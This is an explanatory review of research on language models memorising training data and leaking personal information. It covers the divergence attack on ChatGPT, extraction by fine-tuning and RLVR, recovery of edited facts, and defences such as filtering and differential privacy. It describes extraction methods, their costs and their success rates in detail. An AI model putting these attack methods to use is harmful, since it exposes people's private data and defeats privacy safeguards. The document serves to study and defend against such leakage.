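Nasr and colleagues then developed a divergence attack, which makes a chat model drop its conversational style and write like a base model. ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times more often under this attack than it normally did. The team spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, several hundred of them over 1,000 characters long. They estimated that a larger budget would yield at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, and probably many more.

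The researchers checked 15,000 outputs from the attack for personally identifiable information (PII) and found memorised PII in 16.9% of them. Of the outputs that seemed to contain PII, 85.8% contained real PII rather than details the model had made up. Their definition included names, birthdays, social media handles and web addresses as well as phone numbers and email addresses, so not all of these outputs exposed someone's private contact details.

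Another of their experiments shows more directly that alignment had made ChatGPT less likely to reproduce memorized text but had not removed its ability to do so. The team took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the model the beginning of each, without the divergence attack. ChatGPT completed the last 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases and with small differences in another 4%. It failed to reproduce the remaining passages, more than 90% of the total, although it had produced them all under attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, given the same beginnings, completed 75% exactly.

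This is strong evidence that ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour concealed memorised text that was still in the weights. It does not isolate RLHF as the cause, because the instruct model was also aligned to some extent and the two models differ in format. ChatGPT had also reproduced these passages before, so the 75% figure is a poor guide to how much other training data either model would complete.

The attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but on none of the other production models that Nasr and colleagues tested. It was untargeted, so an attacker could collect whatever personal data appeared but couldn't choose whose. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They suspect that ChatGPT was especially vulnerable because OpenAI had trained it on the same text many times. If so, it memorised so much because of pretraining, not RLHF. Their result shows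 that a model can pass standard extraction tests and still hold a large amount of recoverable text, but not that current assistants leak at similar rates.

### What attacks have recovered since

Later research on open models suggests that most standard methods recover very little training data from aligned models. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on three aligned Llama models, and they produced verbatim copies of at least 50 tokens in 0% to 1.4% of outputs. A stronger method, which requires the weights and further training, did so in 2.8% to 6.0% of outputs, or up to 18.8% if near-verbatim copies count. People with only black-box access can't use the stronger method as it stands, although some companies let customers fine-tune their models.

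Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker who generates 100,000 outputs would get about 1,000 copied passages, though many might be duplicates or harmless public text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier evaluations either took the model's most probable answer or made a single query, which may not reflect how people use deployed models. Such tests in effect measure what an attacker can extract in one attempt.

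Models can also disclose data from the later stages of training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models readily reproduce examples from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that searching for approximate text matches would undercount them at least tenfold. This seems to conflict with the finding by Pappu and colleagues that a model memorised fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts. However, the two studies used different models and training data, and counting passages with similar meaning finds more matches than requiring nearly identical characters. Matching by meaning matters for privacy because a paraphrase of a user's medical question can reveal as much as an exact copy. It is less informative about phone numbers, which are useless if one digit is wrong.

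### Memory or guesswork

A model asked in a test for a particular person's email address may guess it from the name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that much of the PII leakage in earlier studies was such guesswork, and that those studies therefore overstated the privacy risk from memorisation.

To test this, they measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. For a prompt *p* and a target *s*, such as a phone number, the basic form of their cue score is

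$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

If a prompt contains a company's fax number and the ten-digit phone number that follows has the same first nine digits, the cue score is 0.9. A correct answer is then very weak evidence of memorisation, since the model had to supply only one digit. Luo and colleagues propose counting correct answers as evidence of memorisation only when the cue score is low.

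They applied this standard to three multilingual base models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check which contact details it contained. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers from pages in 32 languages.

In the first test, each model received the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate was nearly zero in every language.

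In the second test, the model received a person's name, sometimes with another contact detail, and had to supply the missing email address or phone number. The largest model recovered about 0.06% of the email addresses and almost none of the phone numbers. About 80% of the email addresses the models recovered were Gmail addresses, mostly in common formats built from the person's name. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and their digits also appeared in the person's email address given in the prompt.

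The strongest evidence that the models were guessing comes from contact details that were not in the training data. The models could reconstruct these too when the prompt contained strong cues. They also assigned similar probabilities to seen and unseen details that overlapped equally with the prompt. Eight membership-inference attacks did little better than chance at identifying which passages containing email addresses had been in the training data (AUROC 0.50 to 0.60).

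Luo and colleagues also had the models list email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. They describe the leakage as negligible because the true positive rate was below 1% for every model, but the largest model still produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Some of the email addresses were generic, such as a company's information desk, and a made-up phone number can match a real one by chance. Still, a low rate does not by itself show that the risk is small when a model can easily generate hundreds of thousands of candidates.

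Their standard also excludes some genuine memorisation. Many people's email addresses resemble their names, so restricting the test to prompts with weak cues leaves out many of the addresses that an attacker would look for. When the cue score is high, a correct answer could come from either memorisation or guessing.

The models were also small by current standards, and larger models tend to memorise more. Luo and colleagues did not test aligned models or specialised extraction attacks, and they acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to black-box access. Their results are a reason to doubt some earlier figures for PII leakage, but they don't show that larger commercial models hold little personal data.

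The objection applies most directly to tests that supply part of the answer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could produce email addresses from the Enron corpus, and that accuracy could be 100 times higher when the prompt gave extra information such as the email domain (the part after the @ sign). A model given the domain has to produce only the rest of the address, so some of the improvement may come from guessing.

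The objection is much weaker against the ChatGPT results of Nasr and colleagues. Their divergence attack named nobody, so the prompt gave no clue to anyone's contact details. The output also included an exact bitcoin address and web addresses containing long random strings, which no model could guess from naming conventions. They also required 50 matching tokens, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely for ordinary text too.

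Guesswork also complicates comparisons between base and aligned models. A base model given a name may guess a plausible email address and sometimes be right. An aligned model that declines to answer gives neither memorised addresses nor correct guesses, so its leakage score is lower even if the base model had memorised none of the addresses. These refusals benefit the people concerned, but a developer can't infer from the lower score how much personal data the weights contain or how much a stronger attack could recover.

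## How later training can bring memorised information back

A model that declines to give out a person's address may still have it in its weights, and few models stay unchanged after alignment. Developers train them further to improve reasoning, and some let customers fine-tune copies. Such training can make the memorised address easier to obtain, even if the new training data is unrelated to that person.

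### Storing information and being able to reach it

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe a model's weights as storing statistical relationships, which guide how the model generates text, usually with some element of chance. The weights contain no list of addresses that a program could look up. The same model might therefore produce a memorised address in one out of ten answers to one question and one out of a million answers to another. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model memorises text during training, but the design of the whole system determines whether that text appears in the output.

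For a direct request, the chance of disclosure is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{disclosure})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{attempt})$$

Suppose that when someone asks for a particular address, a model attempts an answer 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, and that 10% of its attempts are correct. It then discloses the address in 1% of its answers, so someone who samples ten answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If later training raises either rate to 50%, the model discloses the address in 5% of its answers, and the chance of seeing it in ten answers rises to about 40%. Preference training mostly makes attempts less frequent. Later training can undo that, but it can also make attempts more accurate, and counting refusals wouldn't reveal the gain in accuracy.

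Training on other facts can make an address more likely because all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights. If a training step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction *d*, the log-probability of address *a* in answer to question *q* changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(a\mid q)\;\approx\;\eta\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid q),\,d\big\rangle$$

The gradient in this formula is the direction that would raise the address's probability fastest. A training step that points partly in that direction makes the address more likely, even if the address isn't in the training data. Questions about someone's birthday and their email address both require the model to retrieve a detail from a name, so training that improves its answers to one may improve its answers to the other. The product can also be negative, in which case unrelated training makes memorised text less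 likely to appear. RLHF had this effect on slightly more than half of the memorised programs in the experiment by Pappu and colleagues.

### Recalling addresses after training on facts

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* tested this with RLVR and email addresses. The researchers collected pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus and discarded those whose address followed one of six common patterns, such as firstname.surname. They drew 200 pairs from the rest. As decoys, they invented 100 people with Enron addresses that do not occur in the corpus.

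They then trained three instruction-tuned models on 1,052 short factual questions about obscure subjects. The questions contained no email addresses, and the researchers describe them as free of PII, although one asks for a named person's birthday, which Nasr and colleagues counted as PII. Such questions also have the same form as a request for someone's email address, so the training was closer to the test than training on mathematics would have been.

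For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An answer earned 1 if it contained the correct string, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. The algorithm then compared each reward *r_i* with the others for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes the answer more likely if *A_i* is positive and less likely if it is negative. When two of the 16 answers are right and the rest are wrong, each right answer gets a value of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. When all 16 are wrong in the same way, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training therefore mainly strengthens facts that the model can already retrieve occasionally, including a memorised address that it rarely produces.

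The researchers ran the targeted and untargeted probes before and after training. They used five wordings of each probe, sampled ten answers per wording and reported the maximum recall. The table gives recall as a number of addresses, along with the refusal rates on the targeted probe.

| Model | Targeted addresses recalled, out of 200 | Real addresses listed in the untargeted probe | Refusal rate |
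|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models, provides the clearest evidence that training improved access to the addresses, because its recall more than doubled while its refusal rate stayed the same. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because weaker refusals might explain part of the increase in recall. Refusal rates in the two Qwen models fell by 5 to 6 percentage points, while recall rose by 4.5 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger. Refusals in Qwen3.5-397B fell by more than two-fifths, although the researchers describe refusals as largely unchanged.

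A model might also have become better at guessing. The researchers argue against this because recall of decoy addresses stayed at zero throughout training, which they show for Qwen3-8B. But each decoy combined a fragment of a name with an arbitrary two-digit number, which no model could work out from the name. Some of the real addresses may have been easier to guess despite the filter, for instance if they used a nickname. In the untargeted probe, which gave no names, the share of genuine addresses in DeepSeek-V3.1's lists barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. The model was therefore not simply inventing more addresses, though it could have constructed some real ones from the company's usual format if it knew the names of Enron's staff.

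A matched model that never saw the addresses would be a better control for guessing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *Sleeping Secrets*. They found that further training helped smaller models recover associations they had learned earlier, but did not improve the model that had never seen them (13% before and after). Further training also produced almost no gain after explicit unlearning (71.0% to 71.3% in one setting and 32.0% both times in another).

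The reward in the RLVR experiment did not penalise wrong candidates that appeared alongside the right one, so the models may also have learned to offer several possibilities in one answer. If they did the same with email addresses, each answer would count as several guesses, effectively enlarging the attack budget. The addresses would still be real, but part of the increase would come from the extra guesses.

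The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. The researchers reported the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest recall, which tends to overstate the effect in a version chosen for other reasons. They also used a single random seed and no KL penalty, and adding the penalty might make the increase smaller. All the evidence concerns exact matches of one kind of PII in one English-language corpus. The largest model leaked most, but size may not be the reason, because the three models also differ in design and pretraining data. The researchers did not compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, so the effect may not be specific to reinforcement learning.

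Still, an increase from 31 addresses to 74 is too large to dismiss as chance. Refusals did not change in DeepSeek-V3.1, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 60 general-knowledge questions showed no sustained decline. A developer who tested only for refusals and general ability could therefore release the retrained model without noticing that it disclosed more addresses.

### Passages from books

A model can guess a short email address but not a long passage from a book. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce such passages. They trained the models to turn plot summaries into prose in a given author's style, as a commercial writing assistant might, and then gave them summaries from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

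Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from these books. After fine-tuning, the longest verbatim passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami reproduced passages by more than 30 other writers, so they must have learned those passages before fine-tuning.

The paper's best-known figures use a different measure, book memorisation coverage. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each excerpt of a book and marked every run of at least five words that matched any part of the book. Coverage is the share of the book's words in at least one such run, excluding runs that also appeared in the prompt. Average coverage was 7.4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. Across the three fine-tuned models, it was 35.2% when the training and test books shared an author and 48.5% when they did not. For some books it reached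 85–90%.

Cooper argued in September 2026 that these coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorisation. A five-word match is far shorter than the usual minimum of about 37 words, so many of the matches could be common phrases. Chance matches are also more likely because the procedure generates 100 answers per excerpt, which amounts to about 100 times the text of the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no single answer reproduced more than 20 consecutive words from its excerpt.

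Cooper's other main objection is that a capable model could use the prompts to produce short phrases from the book without having memorised them. Each summary was about half as long as the original excerpt, kept its events in order and included names and distinctive words. Removing exact five-word overlaps with the prompt does not stop a model from recombining these details into a phrase from the book. To measure this effect, the researchers would have needed to run the same procedure on books published after the models' training data ended.

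Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction, since nobody could reconstruct hundreds of consecutive words from a summary. Cooper also thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal large amounts of memorised text in leading models. The dispute is about how much of each book the experiment recovered.

A revised version of the paper includes some of the information that Cooper found missing, though it does not mention the critique. When the training and test authors differed, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered text, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. This implies that the long runs covered a little under 3% of the average book, which supports Cooper's complaint about the headline figures. But the share was much higher in some cases. For GPT-4o, long runs covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*.

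In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues also estimate how much coverage arises by chance. When they compared a book with text that the models had written from summaries of an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1%. The fine-tuned models' averages are well above this, so chance phrases alone can't explain them. But because the summaries described a different book, this control can't show how much a summary of the right book contributes. In another check, the similarity between a summary and its excerpt was almost unrelated to the length of the longest verbatim run. This supports the evidence from long passages, which Cooper had already accepted, but is weak evidence about the short ones.

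The choice of fine-tuning data also mattered. On *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as training on Murakami, while training on synthetic stories recovered much less. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on text from pretraining reactivates other text the model learned during pretraining. Cooper points out that synthetic stories still tripled GPT-4o's coverage, from 6.3% to 19.4%, without lengthening its longest run of 18 words. But with the same synthetic data, Gemini and DeepSeek produced runs of 64 and 90 words, so even invented text can bring back some memorised passages.

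### The same model before and after alignment

Meta released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could compare the same books at each stage. The base model reached 92.0% coverage and reproduced a run of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned version reached between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data was in English.

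The coverage figures have the weaknesses that Cooper identified, but a run of 2,680 words shows that the base model had memorised some of this text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, also found entire books in some open models without chat training, though the amount varied widely between books and models. The instruction-tuned Llama's lowest score was no higher than the average for unrelated books, so an ordinary test would have suggested that it had memorised little or nothing. Its recovery after fine-tuning on another author's work indicates that much of the text was still in the model.

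The comparison combines all of Meta's training between the two versions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from preference training rather than instruction tuning. Coverage after fine-tuning stayed below the base model's highest score, so the comparison doesn't show full recovery either. Some text may have become permanently harder to recover, or a different kind of fine-tuning might have recovered more.

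Cooper's objections to the paper's copyright claims are weaker when applied to privacy. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o answers cost at least $11,500, or roughly $140 a book, and says the results were scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. Such fragments can't replace a novel, but a single sentence from someone's medical letter could do serious harm. However, the researchers wrote their prompts from the books, and someone looking for a stranger's letter would rarely have a summary of it. Recovery was also strongly correlated with a book's popularity, and most private documents appear online far less often than a bestseller.

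The fine-tuned models also reproduced passages that the prompt had not described. Among verbatim runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from a different part of the book, so the summary could hardly have supplied their wording. Fine-tuning might therefore increase spontaneous disclosure too, if a user who asks for one text receives memorised parts of another.

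Google's output filter continued to block recognised passages after fine-tuning, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. Fine-tuning doesn't disable the filter, because the filter checks finished text and doesn't depend on the model's weights.

### Fine-tuning that weakens contextual privacy

Further training can also make a model disclose information that it never memorised, such as the contents of a user's mailbox. Goel and colleagues call this privacy collapse. In their main experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two replies that completed the task. In the cautious reply, the assistant either used only the information the user had provided or asked permission to look elsewhere. In the proactive reply, it used other information without asking. For example, when the user asked about a recent appointment, the proactive assistant also mentioned their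 back pain and offered articles about it.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each of six models, one on the proactive replies and one on the cautious ones. They then tested all the copies on the 493 scenarios of PrivacyLens, which are unrelated to the training requests. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model correctly judged that it should not share the information.

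| Model | Before fine-tuning | After proactive replies | After cautious replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The proactive replies reduced scores by about 70% on average from each model's starting score. The researchers call the effect of the cautious replies negligible, at under 1.5%, but the table shows that three of the six models lost between 14% and 17%. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to have lowered scores somewhat, though much less than the proactive replies did.

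These results probably overstate how much more the models would disclose in practice. PrivacyLens normally examines the message an agent writes, but Goel and colleagues asked the models a yes-or-no question about whether sharing was acceptable. Random answers would score around 50%, so a score of 1.6% means GPT-4o mini had learned to say yes almost every time. It may have lost its judgement about privacy, or merely become more inclined to agree. CIMemories gives better evidence about actual disclosure because the models wrote complete messages using facts about a user. On that test, performance fell by only about 15% on average.

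It's also debatable whether the proactive data was benign. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to write replies that crossed privacy boundaries while presenting this as helpful personalisation, and to record which norm each reply violated. Models trained on these replies had in effect practised ignoring boundaries, if only in minor ways.

The researchers' tests with existing datasets avoid this problem. In these tests, they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 examples from each of several sources and measured the relative fall in the PrivacyLens score.

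| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, by contrast, caused a drop of only 1.7%, so fine-tuning does not always weaken contextual privacy. Goel and colleagues suspect that the harmful datasets teach models a general habit of treating any available information as free to use. This would explain the result for the code, which contained no conversations or personal data. They did not test the explanation directly.

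Other safety tests did not reveal the decline in privacy. After training on empathetic or customer support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved. The researchers also compared Llama 3 8B's internal states before and after training on the proactive replies. The patterns associated with common-sense answers stayed almost the same, while those separating private from shareable information changed sharply in the later layers and reversed in the last one. This comparison used only 50 scenarios and one small model, but it fits the finding that privacy can deteriorate even when other abilities do not.

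The damage seems to require a change to the weights. Goel and colleagues found no significant effect when they put up to 256 examples of proactive help into the prompt instead of training on them. Wang and colleagues did get GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to leak by putting examples in the prompt, but those examples showed an assistant giving out private information outright. Goel and colleagues trained models only with supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a later round of RLHF or DPO would cause the same problem.

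Developers can limit the damage by choosing the fine-tuning data more carefully. Goel and colleagues used a model's internal states to find the 10% of empathetic conversations that pushed it furthest from protecting privacy. In these, users often described their feelings and the assistant responded in kind. Removing them reduced the loss from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. Adding cautious examples to the deliberately proactive data was less effective. GPT-4o mini lost 65% of its original score even when cautious examples made up half of the mixture.

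## Removing information instead of training the model to withhold it

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* found that training on unrelated facts made memorised email addresses easier to extract. This could happen because the addresses were still in the weights. Developers can try to keep such information out of the weights by cleaning the corpus before training or by limiting what the model learns from any one document. They can also try to remove it later by editing the finished model. These methods deal mainly with memorised data, not with information the model guesses or reads while in use.

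### Cleaning the corpus

The simplest measure is to delete duplicates from the training data, because models memorise text word for word mostly when they see it many times. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy researchers worry too much about verbatim memorisation, cites evidence that exact extraction usually requires repetition and that text seen fewer than four times in training poses little risk. Deduplication should therefore reduce both spontaneous and deliberately prompted disclosure while removing only extra copies of text.

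Deleting identical pages isn't enough, though. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that approximate copies also cause memorisation, so a phone number on fifty slightly different pages could survive deduplication and still end up in the weights. Repetition also seems to matter less in fine-tuning. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on German hospital discharge summaries and found that how often a name appeared in them explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it.

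Developers can also delete personal data from the training data, which is called scrubbing. The software that finds personal data makes mistakes. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) scrubbed court records with a tool that is about 86% accurate. They also note that scrubbing is expensive and that a reader may still work out private facts from the details that remain. Scrubbing can remove useful information too. A program that deletes every phone number will delete a pharmacy's, and a model that never learned that number may make one up.

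### Filtering and later fine-tuning

The best evidence that filtering withstands attack concerns dangerous knowledge, not personal data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on subjects related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The stricter, keyword-only filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from the final phase. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

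The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of these subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering therefore protected against the accidental recovery that makes refusals unreliable.

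O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. A stranger's address is precise knowledge, and filtering might work even better for addresses than for biology, because someone with biology papers can teach a filtered model what it missed, while someone looking for an address doesn't have it to train on.

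Personal data would be harder to filter, however. Documents about biological threats share a vocabulary, while private addresses appear on pages about every subject and look just like public ones. A model may not learn a scientific field from a few missed papers, but it could learn an address from a single missed page if the training data contains enough copies of it. The experiment supports filtering personal data in principle, but it does not show that a developer could find enough of that data.

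Filtering also does little for contextual privacy. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Similarly, an assistant trained on data scrubbed of personal information could still forward a medical letter to the wrong person. Handling such a letter properly depends more on a model's tendencies than on the facts it knows, and a model that has seen little personal information might be worse at recognising what people keep private. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models less able to use dangerous information in the prompt, but none of them withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning.

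### Differential privacy

Filtering works only if the developer can recognise personal data. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much the trained model can depend on any one record, whatever the record contains. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible trained models,

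$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The probabilities come from randomness in the training. If ε and δ are both zero, including the record doesn't change them. A larger ε lets the record have more influence, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main bound fails. At ε = 2, including a record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times what it would be without the record, plus δ. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000.

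The same bound applies to anything people later do with the model, as long as they don't use the record again. If an attack would have a one in a million chance of producing a woman's address from a model trained without her record, training with the record at ε = 2 would raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. This limit holds whether the attacker rewords prompts, samples many answers, fine-tunes the model or inspects its weights, while refusal training has no comparable guarantee.

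The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, computes separately how each example would adjust the weights at each training step, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the combined result. This prevents any single example from having an effect large enough to stand out from the noise.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). To test for memorisation, the team prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly or nearly so. They detected no memorisation, although every non-private Gemma model showed some. Google had filtered personal information out of Gemma 2's training data in the same way, so filtering alone doesn't explain the difference.

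The differential privacy guarantee covers one 1,024-token sequence at a time, not one person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. By a standard property of differential privacy, seven copies raise the effective ε from 2 to 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 1.2 million, and they raise δ as well. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of pages therefore has almost no formal protection. Differential privacy works best after deduplication, and for people whose data appears only once or twice.

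### What differential privacy costs

Google compared VaultGemma with a recent non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, released in 2019. The table shows three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

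Google concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from its newer architecture and training recipe. The gap is the largest of the three benchmarks on TriviaQA, which depends on recalling particular facts. This is expected, because private training limits what a model can learn from a few documents.

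Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this loss of facts in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by training GPT-2 on invented facts at several privacy levels. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and VaultGemma's TriviaQA score shows that a large model trained with differential privacy can still learn some facts. But the noise that keeps a model from learning a private address also interferes with learning rare facts that users want.

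The models in their other experiments made things up rather than simply leaving gaps. When VaultGemma wrote articles on scientific topics, an automatic check found support for 39.5% of its claims on average, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predated all the articles used for the check. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

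### Protecting records used in fine-tuning

Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning takes less compute than using it throughout training. This protects the fine-tuning records, but *VaultGemma* warns that it does not erase anything the model memorised in pretraining and may create a false sense of security.

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three other ways to protect fine-tuning records, including unlearning and DPO. For DPO, they marked passages with personal data masked as preferred over the originals. They gave the models the text that came before a name in the records and checked what the models generated next. On the discharge summaries, differential privacy reduced the reproduction of names from anywhere in the records by more than 60%, the most of any method, but training was unstable and the results varied considerably between runs. When the researchers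 sampled 32 answers per prompt, DPO and unlearning protected the names better. Applying DPO to the differentially private model did not combine the strengths of both, and under repeated sampling the combination leaked more than DPO alone.

This is one of the better results for preference training against a deliberate attack. But the DPO examples closely resembled the attack, since both used passages that came just before personal data in the records. The experiment shows that preference training can resist repeated sampling on the kind of prompt it covers, but not that the protection would survive a different kind of prompt or later fine-tuning.

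Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tried to prevent memorisation without labelling any personal data. They split the records into two halves and trained a reference model on one. While training the target model on the other half, they penalised any token *x_t* for which

$$\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})>\tau$$

Here *x_{<t}* is the text before the token and τ is a chosen threshold. Both models can learn how doctors describe a disease, but only the target is trained on a particular patient's diagnosis, so a large gap suggests memorisation. If the gap stays below τ = 0.1 for every token of a ten-token phone number, the target is at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the reference to produce the number.

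On student essays and clinical cases, the penalty brought memorisation close to that of a model that had never trained on the records, with little loss of performance. Differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. However, the penalty lacks differential privacy's formal guarantee, and in its basic form the released model learns from only half the records. It would also fail to suppress an address that appears in both halves, because both models would learn it. Stopping training earlier also prevented much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare details in otherwise predictable text, a form that personal data often takes.

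### Editing facts out of a finished model

A developer who receives a deletion request after release would have to retrain the model on a cleaned corpus to remove the information that way. Model editing is quicker. It changes selected weights so that the model no longer gives a particular answer. Patil and colleagues set the standard test for such deletion in 2023. They edited facts one at a time out of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and then tried to recover each fact within 20 candidate answers. In one class of attack, they searched the model's internal layers for traces of the answer. In another, which needed no access to the weights, they used automatic rewordings of the question.

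The standard edit trained the model to give a meaningless reply instead of the fact. Patil and colleagues describe this as the same basic strategy as using RLHF to withhold information. The edit almost always worked on the original question, but attackers recovered 38% of the facts with access to the weights and 29% without it. With access to the weights and only one guess, they still recovered 18%. The table compares three versions of the edit on the same facts, using the stronger of two attacks on the weights.

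| What the edit does | Recovered with the weights | Recovered by rewording | Accuracy lost on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a meaningless reply | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| Makes the true answer improbable | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| Also blurs predictions in the internal layers | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |

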